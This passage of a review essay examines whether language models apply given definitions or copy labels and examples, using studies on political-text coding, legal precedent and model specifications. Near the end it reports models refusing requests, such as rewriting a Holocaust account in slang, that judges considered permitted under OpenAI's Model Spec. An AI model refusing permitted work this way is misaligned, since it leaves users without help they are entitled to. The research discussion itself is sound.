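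The study is less informative about borderline cases. People agreed on 89% of the questions about telling categories apart, so most were probably easy, and many models did well on them before the training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) reports a much harder test, using images that researchers generated to target particular models. Even when all ten people who saw an image put it in the same category, the four models agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time, where chance was 50%. Ordinary photographs would surely give better results, but a case that is clear to everyone may still fall on the wrong side of a model's boundary.

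### Whether concepts have to come before values

In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that AI systems and people have to share concepts before they can share values. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both, so a child and an adult who both want to share juice fairly may disagree about what a fair share is. Similarly, a program that has learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them won't protect the right animals when told to protect wolves.

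*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how a machine that ignores a person's concepts can misread what they want. In its example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food.

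A better observer considers Alice's preferences and her understanding of the route together. Suppose it initially assigns equal probabilities to her preferring either place and, independently, to her knowing or not knowing about the building. Of the four equally likely combinations, only "prefers the bakery and knows" conflicts with her trip to the restaurant. She prefers the bakery in one of the remaining three, so the observer gives that preference a probability of 1/3 instead of ruling it out. If she later goes to the bakery when an open street leads there, only "prefers the bakery and doesn't know" fits both trips.

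In simulated mazes with the same structure, a program that considered only preferences confidently inferred the wrong ones, while a program that considered both inferred the right ones. The judgments of 100 people who watched the same routes were much closer to the second program's.

This example also suggests the strongest reply to the argument. The successful observer knows that the building is unlocked and works out that Alice doesn't know this, so it understands what she wants without sharing her concept of the building. People don't need identical concepts to cooperate either. Rane and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that one person may think of a red apple and another of a green one, and that people sort out such differences by talking. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) goes further, arguing that robust value alignment requires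 linguistic communication.

The reply weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. The observer could work out what Alice believed only because "doesn't know about the building" was among the possibilities it considered. A machine that can't represent how people draw a boundary can't take that boundary into account. So a machine may not need to use people's concepts, but it needs to predict their judgments. On linguistic acceptability, the models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested predicted a person's scores much less accurately than another person did.

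Even perfect prediction of people's judgments would leave some questions about values open. A machine pouring juice for two children could predict that they will compare amounts by the height of the juice, and calculate that equal heights in glasses of different widths are unequal amounts. Neither result would settle whether the fair division is equal heights or equal amounts.

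## Whether language models follow the definitions or the examples they are given

Someone who doubts that a model applies a concept as they would can put their own definition in the prompt. They can also add demonstrations, which are correctly labeled texts. Researchers who use models to label texts often do both, then compare the model's labels with people's. High agreement shows that the model's labels are right, but not how it arrived at them.

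Political scientists have a codebook for recording who did what to whom. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an Algerian activist's hunger strike. Announcing the strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it as yielding. A model that labels the strike itself "protest" may have applied the definition, relied on the ordinary meaning of "protest", or copied the label of a similar report in the prompt. All three lead to the same label here, but if the researcher changes the definition, a model that relies on the word's ordinary meaning will label events as before.

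### Attaching definitions to the wrong names

Researchers can separate these sources by making them conflict. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, did this with three collections of texts: American news reports of protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. They put each category's definition under another category's name, so the definition of a rally might appear under "march". The model then labelled texts using the rearranged codebook, without demonstrations.

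Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 texts from each collection under ten different rearrangements.

| Texts | Labels available | Matches the moved definition | Keeps the original label | Other label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Manifestos | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

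Picking labels at random would match the moved definitions 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time, so Mistral hardly followed them.

But Mistral didn't simply ignore the moved definitions, which seem to have disrupted its labelling more than they guided it. When it was given only the category names, its F1 scores were about 0.65, 0.44 and 0.39 on the three collections. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses members of a category or includes non-members. It isn't the same as the share of correct answers, but comparing the two suggests that Mistral would have kept more of the original labels without the moved definitions. The difference is largest for the violence reports, where about two thirds of its answers fitted neither the old arrangement nor the new one.

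In a smaller check, with 200 texts per collection and one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B matched the moved definition 24.5% of the time on both protests and violence, but never on manifestos. The study tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the leading commercial models would do.

Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on thousands of texts that people had labelled, which made both more accurate with the ordinary codebook. When the researchers then rearranged the definitions, the models kept the original label more often than before fine-tuning on every collection, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They followed the rearranged definitions more often in only one of the six combinations of model and collection, by 2 points. This is unsurprising, because names and definitions never conflict in the training data, so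 a model can learn to give the right labels without using the definitions.

A familiar name may stop a model from using a definition. A study by He and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 15 categories of political event. When the names were replaced with placeholders such as "LABEL_1", the models still scored 0.57 using short definitions. With demonstrations but no definitions, they scored only 0.15, so they must have been using the definitions. But when the familiar names were attached to the wrong definitions, the score fell to 0.11. This last result probably exaggerates the problem, because the instructions and some of the definitions still contained the old names, so the prompt contradicted itself.

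Adding examples and rules for difficult cases to the definitions raised the average F1 with the ordinary names from 0.57 to 0.63, but slightly lowered the scores with placeholders and with swapped names. Even with these longer definitions, listing the same categories in reverse order changed 21% of the answers, so two copies of a model can disagree on about a fifth of cases just because they were given the same definitions in a different order. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy wouldn't have noticed.

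### Demonstrations against definitions

Many labelling systems find the labelled texts most similar to a new text and add them to the prompt as examples. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, adding these examples to the codebook raised Mistral's F1 from 0.40 to 0.55 on manifestos and from 0.55 to 0.77 on violence in Pakistan. However, a nearest-neighbour program that gave each text the most common label among the same examples achieved 74% to 93% of these gains without using any definitions. The gain on protests was too small for a useful comparison.

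When all the demonstrations had the same label, copying that label was at least as accurate as asking the model. On manifestos, copying was right in 94% of these cases and Mistral in 83%. The models improved on copying when the demonstrations had mixed labels.

Copying the label of a similar example can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In one manifesto sentence, the Welsh party Plaid Cymru said that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. The human label was market regulation. The most similar demonstration, about wanting a successful economy for Wales, was labelled economic growth. Mistral gave the same label, even though the prompt contained the definition of market regulation.

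Demonstrations might help because of their texts or because of their labels. To find out, Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels throughout the demonstrations without changing the texts. The table shows how often a model that had chosen one of the two labels before the swap chose the other afterward.

| Swapped labels | Mistral-7B, demonstrations only | Mistral-7B, with the original codebook | Llama-3.3-70B, demonstrations only | Llama-3.3-70B, with the original codebook |
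|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and environmentalism | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |
| Protest and rally | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Assassination and terrorism | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |

Without a codebook, the larger model copied the swapped labels more readily than the smaller one. Adding the codebook made the larger model much more resistant in two of the three cases. Some of this resistance may come from the category names, which the prompts without a codebook didn't list. Neither model resisted the swap of assassination and terrorism very much, perhaps because many attacks could be called either.

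The researchers then moved every definition to a new label and compared demonstrations that kept the old labels with demonstrations whose labels matched the moved definitions. Scored against the moved definitions, Mistral's F1 was about 0.02 on each collection with the old labels and between 0.49 and 0.70 with the matching ones. So Mistral could give the new answers when the demonstrations supported them.

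This doesn't show that Mistral had started to follow the definitions, because a model could do as well by relying on the demonstrations alone. Copying works just as well when every demonstration is relabelled consistently, so the nearest-neighbour program would still score 0.52 on manifestos, 0.65 on protests and 0.76 on violence, compared with Mistral's 0.49, 0.50 and 0.70.

### Why other studies find that definitions matter

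Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, reached a different conclusion from a similar experiment. They tested GPT-4 and three smaller models on four tasks, including detecting hate speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the second task, where the labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, they tried every way of assigning the definitions to the labels. They concluded that models generally put explicit definitions ahead of what they had learned in training. In one example, LLaMA-3 chose whichever label had the definition of "neutral" under all six arrangements. In the abstract, they are more cautious and write that models often fall back on what they have learned.

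Part of the difference comes from how the two studies measure success. Mishra and colleagues count separately how often an answer matches the moved definition and how often it matches the original label. Mohammadi and colleagues report a single correlation, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance. On the sentence task, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the right definitions and averaged 0.74 across the five wrong arrangements. Mohammadi and colleagues interpret drops like this as evidence that models rely on definitions. That makes sense only if they compared the answers with the original labels, which they don't state plainly.

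If Mohammadi and colleagues compared the answers with the original labels, GPT-4's score fell much less than it would for a model that follows definitions. Three of the five wrong arrangements leave one definition in place, so a model that always followed the definitions would get about a third of the original labels right and score 0. The other two arrangements move all three definitions, and the model would score about −0.42 on them if it were as accurate as GPT-4 and its mistakes were evenly spread. Its average over the five would be about −0.17. A score of 0.74 would therefore mean that GPT-4 mostly kept the usual meanings, as Mistral did on protests. If Mohammadi and colleagues instead compared the answers with the moved definitions, 0.74 would mean that GPT-4 followed them nearly every time.

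They also rewrote definitions to make them false, for instance by defining a contradiction as something that must be true if the first sentence is true. LLaMA-3's score on the sentence task fell from 0.36 with correct definitions to 0.08 with false ones. GPT-4 declined to answer, which is sensible, and a person might also query such a definition. So tests like these partly measure how willing a model is to accept a strange instruction, whereas in practice researchers usually want a model to apply a familiar word a little more broadly or narrowly than normal.

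In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, to identify toxic messages using definitions written for other collections of messages. Two definitions were narrow and required an attack on someone's race, religion or other identity, while others were broad enough to include any disruptive behaviour in a game. The share of messages the models called toxic moved in the right direction, falling by 7 and 12 percentage points under the two narrow definitions and rising by 9 and 13 under the two broadest.

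These definitions changed which cases a familiar concept covers without conflicting with its name. That may be why the models followed them more readily than Mistral followed a definition of "march" that described a rally.

Even so, many individual answers didn't change. Casanova and colleagues first gave the models only the name of the category, then added definitions, examples or both. The extra information corrected 34.8% of the initial errors, and about 21% of those the models had made with more than 90% confidence. Using the right definition raised average accuracy by about two percentage points. The models were about as confident with the wrong definitions as with the right ones, so a researcher who had supplied the wrong definition couldn't tell from the models' confidence.

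A model's existing concept of a category seems to affect how accurately it labels texts. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to each collection's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a collection's definition tended to label that collection more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections. This doesn't prove that the concept caused the accuracy, but it is a reason to ask a model to explain a category before using it to label texts.

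### Stating a definition and applying it

A model that explains a concept well may still label examples of it badly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly.

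When asked whether examples fit a concept, the models were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

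Mancoridis and colleagues compare such answers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. If models make mistakes that no person would, passing the same exam is weaker evidence that they understand.

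The argument is persuasive for haikus but less so for concepts with unclear boundaries. People can also state a view and fail to apply it, as the specialists did when they contradicted their own general statements about behaviour. Some of the models' errors may also have been reasonable disagreements. The examples for psychological biases came from Reddit posts by users asking whether they were overreacting, and whether such a post shows a particular bias can be a matter of judgment.

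The seven models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates are probably out of date. More recent models can apply some detailed codebooks well. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 100 reports of violence in Pakistan using nearly the same codebook that Mishra and colleagues had rearranged. Krippendorff's alpha with the original human labels was 0.64 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an average of 0.46 for the three researchers. The names and definitions agreed in this test, so it doesn't show which the models used.

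### Disagreement on the same texts

Nakamura and colleagues' main test covered 14 published studies in political science. For each, they wrote a codebook for a single yes-or-no category and applied it to 100 texts. The human coders were the three researchers, all PhD students in political science. They had no training for the particular tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, so they had the same instructions as the 13 models. Another 165 people, recruited online, each labelled 20 texts from one of the studies.

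The three coders' alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where they had to decide, for example, whether routine praise in Parliament is emotional. In the seven studies on which the coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and each model's alpha with them was between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the coders' average was 0.28, and each model's alpha with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. Both model ranges exclude Mistral 7B, the oldest model. The online workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did.

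Models also tended to disagree with each other about the same texts that people disagreed about. In the first seven studies, two models picked at random disagreed 7.5% of the time on texts where the three human coders were unanimous, and 25% of the time where the coders were split. The other seven studies gave similar figures. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that both kinds of disagreement come from ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules.

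Difficulty could produce the same pattern. Coders can miss a text's definite answer because the text is long or the relevant passage is easy to overlook, and longer texts did divide the human coders more. Nakamura and colleagues also asked five specialists to label texts from two of the studies. Pairs of specialists agreed on 93% of the texts on which models agreed most and only 60% of those on which models agreed least. This makes lack of expertise an unlikely explanation, but experts can also find an unambiguous text difficult.

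Changing the rules is a better test because the texts stay the same. In one of the 14 studies, coders read advice to American leaders during Cold War crises and decided whether each text was mainly about an opponent's politics or about military matters. One of the researchers then wrote a more detailed codebook, and the coders and models labelled the texts again. Alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between the coders and most recent models also rose, in several cases to between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse, possibly because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

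The reason the new codebook was better is less clear. The two versions printed in the appendix have almost identical rules, and the main difference is that the new one adds four example texts, two political and two military. The printed original breaks the researchers' limit of ten words per rule, so it may be a later version printed by mistake. If it isn't, the examples probably produced much of the improvement that the paper attributes to clearer rules.

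The researchers were also the coders, which is a more serious concern here than in the main test. They had labelled the same texts before, and one of them had written the new rules, so they may have agreed more for reasons unrelated to the codebook. That can't explain why the models' answers moved closer to theirs, or the results for the online workers, who each saw only one version. Alpha was 0.05 among the 10 workers who used the original codebook and 0.36 among the 12 who used the new one. The workers' agreement with the researchers was 60% with the original codebook and 66% with the new one, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

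For the main test, Nakamura and colleagues compared their labels with those of the original coders in three of the studies. They disagreed with the original coders no more than they disagreed with each other. This suggests that their labels weren't unusual, but not that the labels set a high standard, because an alpha of 0.28 isn't difficult to match. The researchers acknowledge that trained coders would probably have agreed more.

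Human-level agreement also does not show that the models used the definitions. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven of the models with every combination of six parts of the prompt. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with the human coders by about 3 percentage points, while the short definition of the category raised it by only 0.6 points. The models could apparently work out most of what they needed from the rest of the prompt. The same may be true of the human coders, but nobody tested them using the codebook without its definitions.

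### What the written codebook leaves out

Training can greatly affect how well coders agree. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for deciding whether politicians are claiming credit for the outcome of a European summit, sharing it, shifting blame or just describing what happened. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached an alpha of 0.78. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some difficult cases in discussion without recording the decisions. A model that receives only the codebook doesn't have those decisions either.

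When a model disagrees with the original labels, the model, the codebook or the label may therefore be wrong. Tai and Li propose reading a sample of the disputed texts alongside the written rules. If the rules clearly support the human label, the model is wrong, and if they clearly support the model's answer, the label is suspect. If the rules are incomplete or contradictory, the researcher should revise them and test the new version on other texts. Sometimes the codebook's concept doesn't settle the case, and the researcher has to make a new decision about what to include.

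Tai and Li tried this on the summit codebook and the one for violence in Pakistan, and found vague or conflicting rules in both. Revising the rules reduced the targeted errors on texts not used in the revision. They compared Llama and Gemma and found that some revisions helped both models, while the effects of others depended on the model. A researcher who has made a codebook clear enough for one model therefore still has to check it before using it with another.

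## Combining written conditions with decided cases

Researchers who find a gap in a codebook can rewrite the rule, or keep it and record how they decided the difficult case. Courts do both, and so do companies that write instructions for AI systems. Recording a decision settles that case, but readers may still disagree about which other cases it applies to.

### A rule with stored exceptions

Psychologists have modelled a simple version of this combination. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, propose that people learn to classify things by forming simple logical rules and remembering occasional exceptions to them. Their model, RULEX, deals with a new thing in two steps:

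1. If the thing matches a stored exception, give it the exception's category.
2. Otherwise, apply the rule.

How many cases an exception covers depends on whether it requires all the features of the original case or only some of them. Suppose a café doesn't admit dogs, but the owner once let in a small, clean, quiet guide dog. Three waiters know the rule and saw the dog. Suppose also that dogs differ in ten yes-or-no features, and that the 1,024 possible kinds are equally common.

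| Waiter | What the waiter remembers about the dog | Kinds of dog the waiter admits |
|---|---|---|
| Cara | All ten features | 1 |
| Dan | It was a quiet guide dog | 256 |
| Eve | It was small and clean | 256 |

Cara and Dan disagree about 255 kinds of dog, or 25%. Dan and Eve admit the same number of kinds but have only 64 in common, so they disagree about 384, or 37.5%. Their kappa is 0, even though they share both the rule and the exception. To agree, they would also need to remember the same features of the dog.

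People can't count on this happening by itself. RULEX forms rules and stores exceptions partly at random, so it predicts that people who study the same cases will often end up with different rules and exceptions. Palmeri and Nosofsky (1993), in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, compared RULEX with an exemplar model. Both models predicted people's average answers well, but each missed some of the ways individuals classified new items. RULEX was better at predicting answers that followed a rule, and the exemplar model was better with those that followed similarity.

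### Statutes and precedents

In law, a statute states conditions and courts decide cases under it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways American law limits disagreement between judges. The doctrine of *stare decisis* requires courts to follow earlier rulings. Federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Judges also have conventions for interpreting statutes, such as keeping closely to the text or considering its purpose, and legislatures and agencies can clarify provisions that cause problems.

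Judges usually give reasons for their decisions, so later courts know more about why a case was decided than the waiters knew about why the owner let the dog in. But a later judge can "distinguish" an earlier case by arguing that the new one differs in a way that matters. A precedent also binds only courts in the same system, so the Massachusetts ruling that a burrito is not a sandwich did not bind the judge in Indiana.

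Even judges who accept the same precedents can disagree about which of them a new case resembles. Suppose a lease forbids a landlord to rent another unit to a shop that sells sandwiches, but doesn't define "sandwich". Courts have ruled, without giving reasons, that cold ham in a split roll is a sandwich and that hot beef and beans in a tortilla is not. A new shop sells cold ham in a tortilla. Either the bread or the filling could explain both earlier rulings. A judge who thinks the bread explains them will decide that the ham wrap isn't a sandwich, while one who thinks the filling does will decide that it is.

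If only the bread and the filling can matter, four rules fit the precedents.

| Rule for sandwiches | Ham in a roll (decided) | Beef and beans in a tortilla (decided) | Ham in a tortilla | Beef and beans in a roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must be in a roll | yes | no | no | yes |
| Must have a cold filling | yes | no | yes | no |
| Must have both | yes | no | no | no |
| Needs only one of them | yes | no | yes | yes |

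A ruling on beef and beans in a roll would help less than one might expect. If the court calls it a sandwich, "must be in a roll" and "needs only one of them" both fit the ruling but give different answers for the ham wrap. If the court says it isn't a sandwich, the two rules that remain also give different answers for the wrap. The ruling would make the judges agree only if both assumed that a single feature was decisive.

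A general statement can settle more. If the court adds that nothing in a tortilla is a sandwich, only two possible rules remain, "must be in a roll" and "must have both". Both exclude the ham wrap, so the judges agree about it. They could still disagree about beef and beans in a roll, but a ruling on that food would now decide between the two rules. The court therefore needs either one statement and one further case, or a fuller statement that only the bread counts. Neither approach would settle whether ham in a pitta is a sandwich, because the word "sandwich" has open texture and no court can list every kind of bread in advance.

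### Principles, rules and examples for AI systems

Companies that develop language models also write documents to guide the models in situations that nobody has foreseen. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Most of it lists considerations for Claude to weigh and explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced professionals to use their judgment rather than follow a rigid checklist.

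Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable. Its constitution for Claude therefore keeps some "hard constraints", which forbid certain high-stakes actions. Anthropic argues against relying on rules more widely because a model may apply them badly in unforeseen situations or follow them too rigidly. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the constitution also contains definitions, many examples of decisions, a ranking of priorities, and a distinction between strong and weak duties.

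Explaining a rule can exclude some readings of it, as the court's statement about tortillas did. But two readers who accept the same considerations can still weigh them differently, as Ana and Ben did with their cups and bowls. The ranking reduces this problem without removing it, since it can't specify the weight of every consideration in every situation.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance for models under five values: staying faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people act for themselves, and working with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports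 that OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style.

The Spec still has a strict order of authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that root-level instructions come only from the document itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can be enough to override a guideline. This order establishes who can make exceptions to each rule, but not always how broadly those exceptions apply.

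The new version also discusses how literally a model should take its instructions. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. For example, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. The same approach applies to the Spec's own instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec's preamble should help resolve ambiguities, so a reader who is unsure about a rule is supposed to consider its purpose, as Fuller recommended for the truck in the park.

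Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples are overdetermined, meaning that several considerations support the same answer. Ham in a roll is overdetermined in the same way, because it is a sandwich under every rule in the table. Examples in which the considerations conflict are the most informative, because they show which one should prevail.

### How consistently models interpret these documents

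In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model critiques and revises its responses using written principles. A model also judges which of two responses better follows a principle, and developers use these judgments to train the final system. If the judging model interprets a principle unusually broadly, the trained model may learn that interpretation.

He and colleagues tested how much such readings vary. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules, then asked five open models whether real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, the models gave differing verdicts on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they differed on more than 85%.

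Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, all five would agree on only 0.87⁵, or about 50%, of cases. If each departed 32% of the time, all five would agree on about 15%. So the typical disagreement on the 20 rules may be modest, but disagreement on the worst ones is probably large. A rule about desiring solely humanity's benefit, for example, is hard to apply to a soup recipe.

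The researchers then chose the five rules with the most disagreement and gave all the models the same strategy for interpreting them. They tried 12 strategies adapted from legal conventions, including narrow and broad readings. Giving no strategy produced the most disagreement, or close to it, on all five rules. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

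Rewriting the rules seemed to work even better. He and colleagues had one model apply five rules under each of the 12 strategies, and another reword the rules so that the verdicts would match. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 verdicts match, 0.414 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly.

| Original requirement | Entropy | Revised requirement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
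| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other listed rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and other cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |

Most of the seven people who compared these revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet the torture rule now covers different cases. A strict reader could say that a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe plainly doesn't break the new one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from changing which cases a rule covers, so that doubtful cases become easy. The test also used a single model with 12 sets of instructions, so it doesn't show that separate models would agree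 on the new wording.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for difficult cases in a 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They used models to write over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One request was for a story that makes shoplifting look exciting and contains no moral lesson. Responses from twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

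The researchers next gave the whole Spec to three other judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked whether responses from five OpenAI models complied. By majority vote, all five responses had problems on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of the requests where the OpenAI models differed most. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of contradictions or ambiguities in the Spec, but it could also reflect imperfect training. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, about the newer version, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

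Disagreement between the three judges is better evidence about the text, because all of them had the text in their prompts. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1%, o3 in 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5%. The kappas below follow from these rates and the agreement Zhang and colleagues report.

| Judges | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 0.34 |
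| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0.50 |

Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter overall, but that explains only part of the disagreement. Claude objected and o3 did not for about 22.5% of all responses, while the reverse happened for about 10%. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the judges would probably agree more on ordinary ones. Newer models may also agree more, but reading the text better can't settle cases that the text leaves undecided.

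Some disagreements were about what a condition meant. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. The judge o3 accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission a failure of factual accuracy.

Other disagreements were about how broadly an exception applies. The Spec lets a model transform text that a user supplies, even if the content would otherwise be sensitive. A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and a model refused. Claude 4 Sonnet applied the exception and judged that the refusal broke the Spec. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal, citing a passage that allows a model to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests.

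Worked examples have the same problem as precedents. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that these refusals contradict an example in the Spec, in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. Both requests concern public health, but a tobacco company's business plan can be accurate, whereas the essay would have to defend a false claim. Someone who thinks truth is the relevant feature can accept the tobacco example and still refuse the essay.

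Developers can also rely more heavily on decided cases. He and colleagues cite Chen and Zhang's *Case Law Grounding* (2024), which uses precedents to align the decisions of people and AI systems. Mishra and colleagues found that similar labelled examples help models with political texts, but someone still has to choose what makes a past case similar. If one model is given the ham roll as a precedent and another is given the burrito, they could reach opposite verdicts on the ham wrap.

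### Asking about the rule or about the facts

The verdict in a decided case can also depend on what the person who decided it was asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking whether a skirt is short can produce a different judgment from asking whether it breaks a dress code that forbids short skirts. They wrote four simple codes, for clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and online comments, each prohibiting three features. They collected 2,000 images or texts for each code, and 20 people judged every item for each kind of question.

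In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person found any of them. In the normative condition, people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

The factual condition produced more violations under all four codes. The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals and 3.5% of individual comments. Among meals whose factual labels were at least 20% divided, it was significant for about 63%.

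People in the factual condition might have lacked context, since what counts as high skin exposure could depend on whether someone is dressed for work. To check this, Balagopalan and colleagues told another group what the judgments were about, such as whether clothes suited an office or school. This group's answers still differed significantly from those in the normative condition. Asking for the verdict after the features instead of before made no significant difference.

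Some of the gap may come from asking three questions instead of one, which gives people three chances to say yes by mistake. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often in the normative condition. This comparison is imperfect too, since someone who has found one reason for a violation may not select the others.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Suppose a person thinks a wrongful accusation is k times as bad as a missed violation, and that the probability of a violation is p. Accusing has an expected cost of k(1 − p), and not accusing has an expected cost of p, so the person should accuse only if

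p > k / (k + 1)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful accusation is twice as bad, it is 67%. Someone who is 60% sure that a skirt is short could reasonably call it short but decline to say that it breaks the dress code. Two people who share a definition and are equally sure about the facts can also reach different verdicts because they disagree about how much worse one mistake is than the other.

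The difference carries over to models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested how well they predicted people's judgments of violations. Training on factual labels made the classifiers less accurate and more likely to report violations that people didn't see. The drop in accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

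A developer who wants a model to enforce a rule should therefore ask people whether each case breaks that rule, and publish the question with the labels. Otherwise, people who reuse the cases as precedents may enforce the rule more strictly than the labelers would have.
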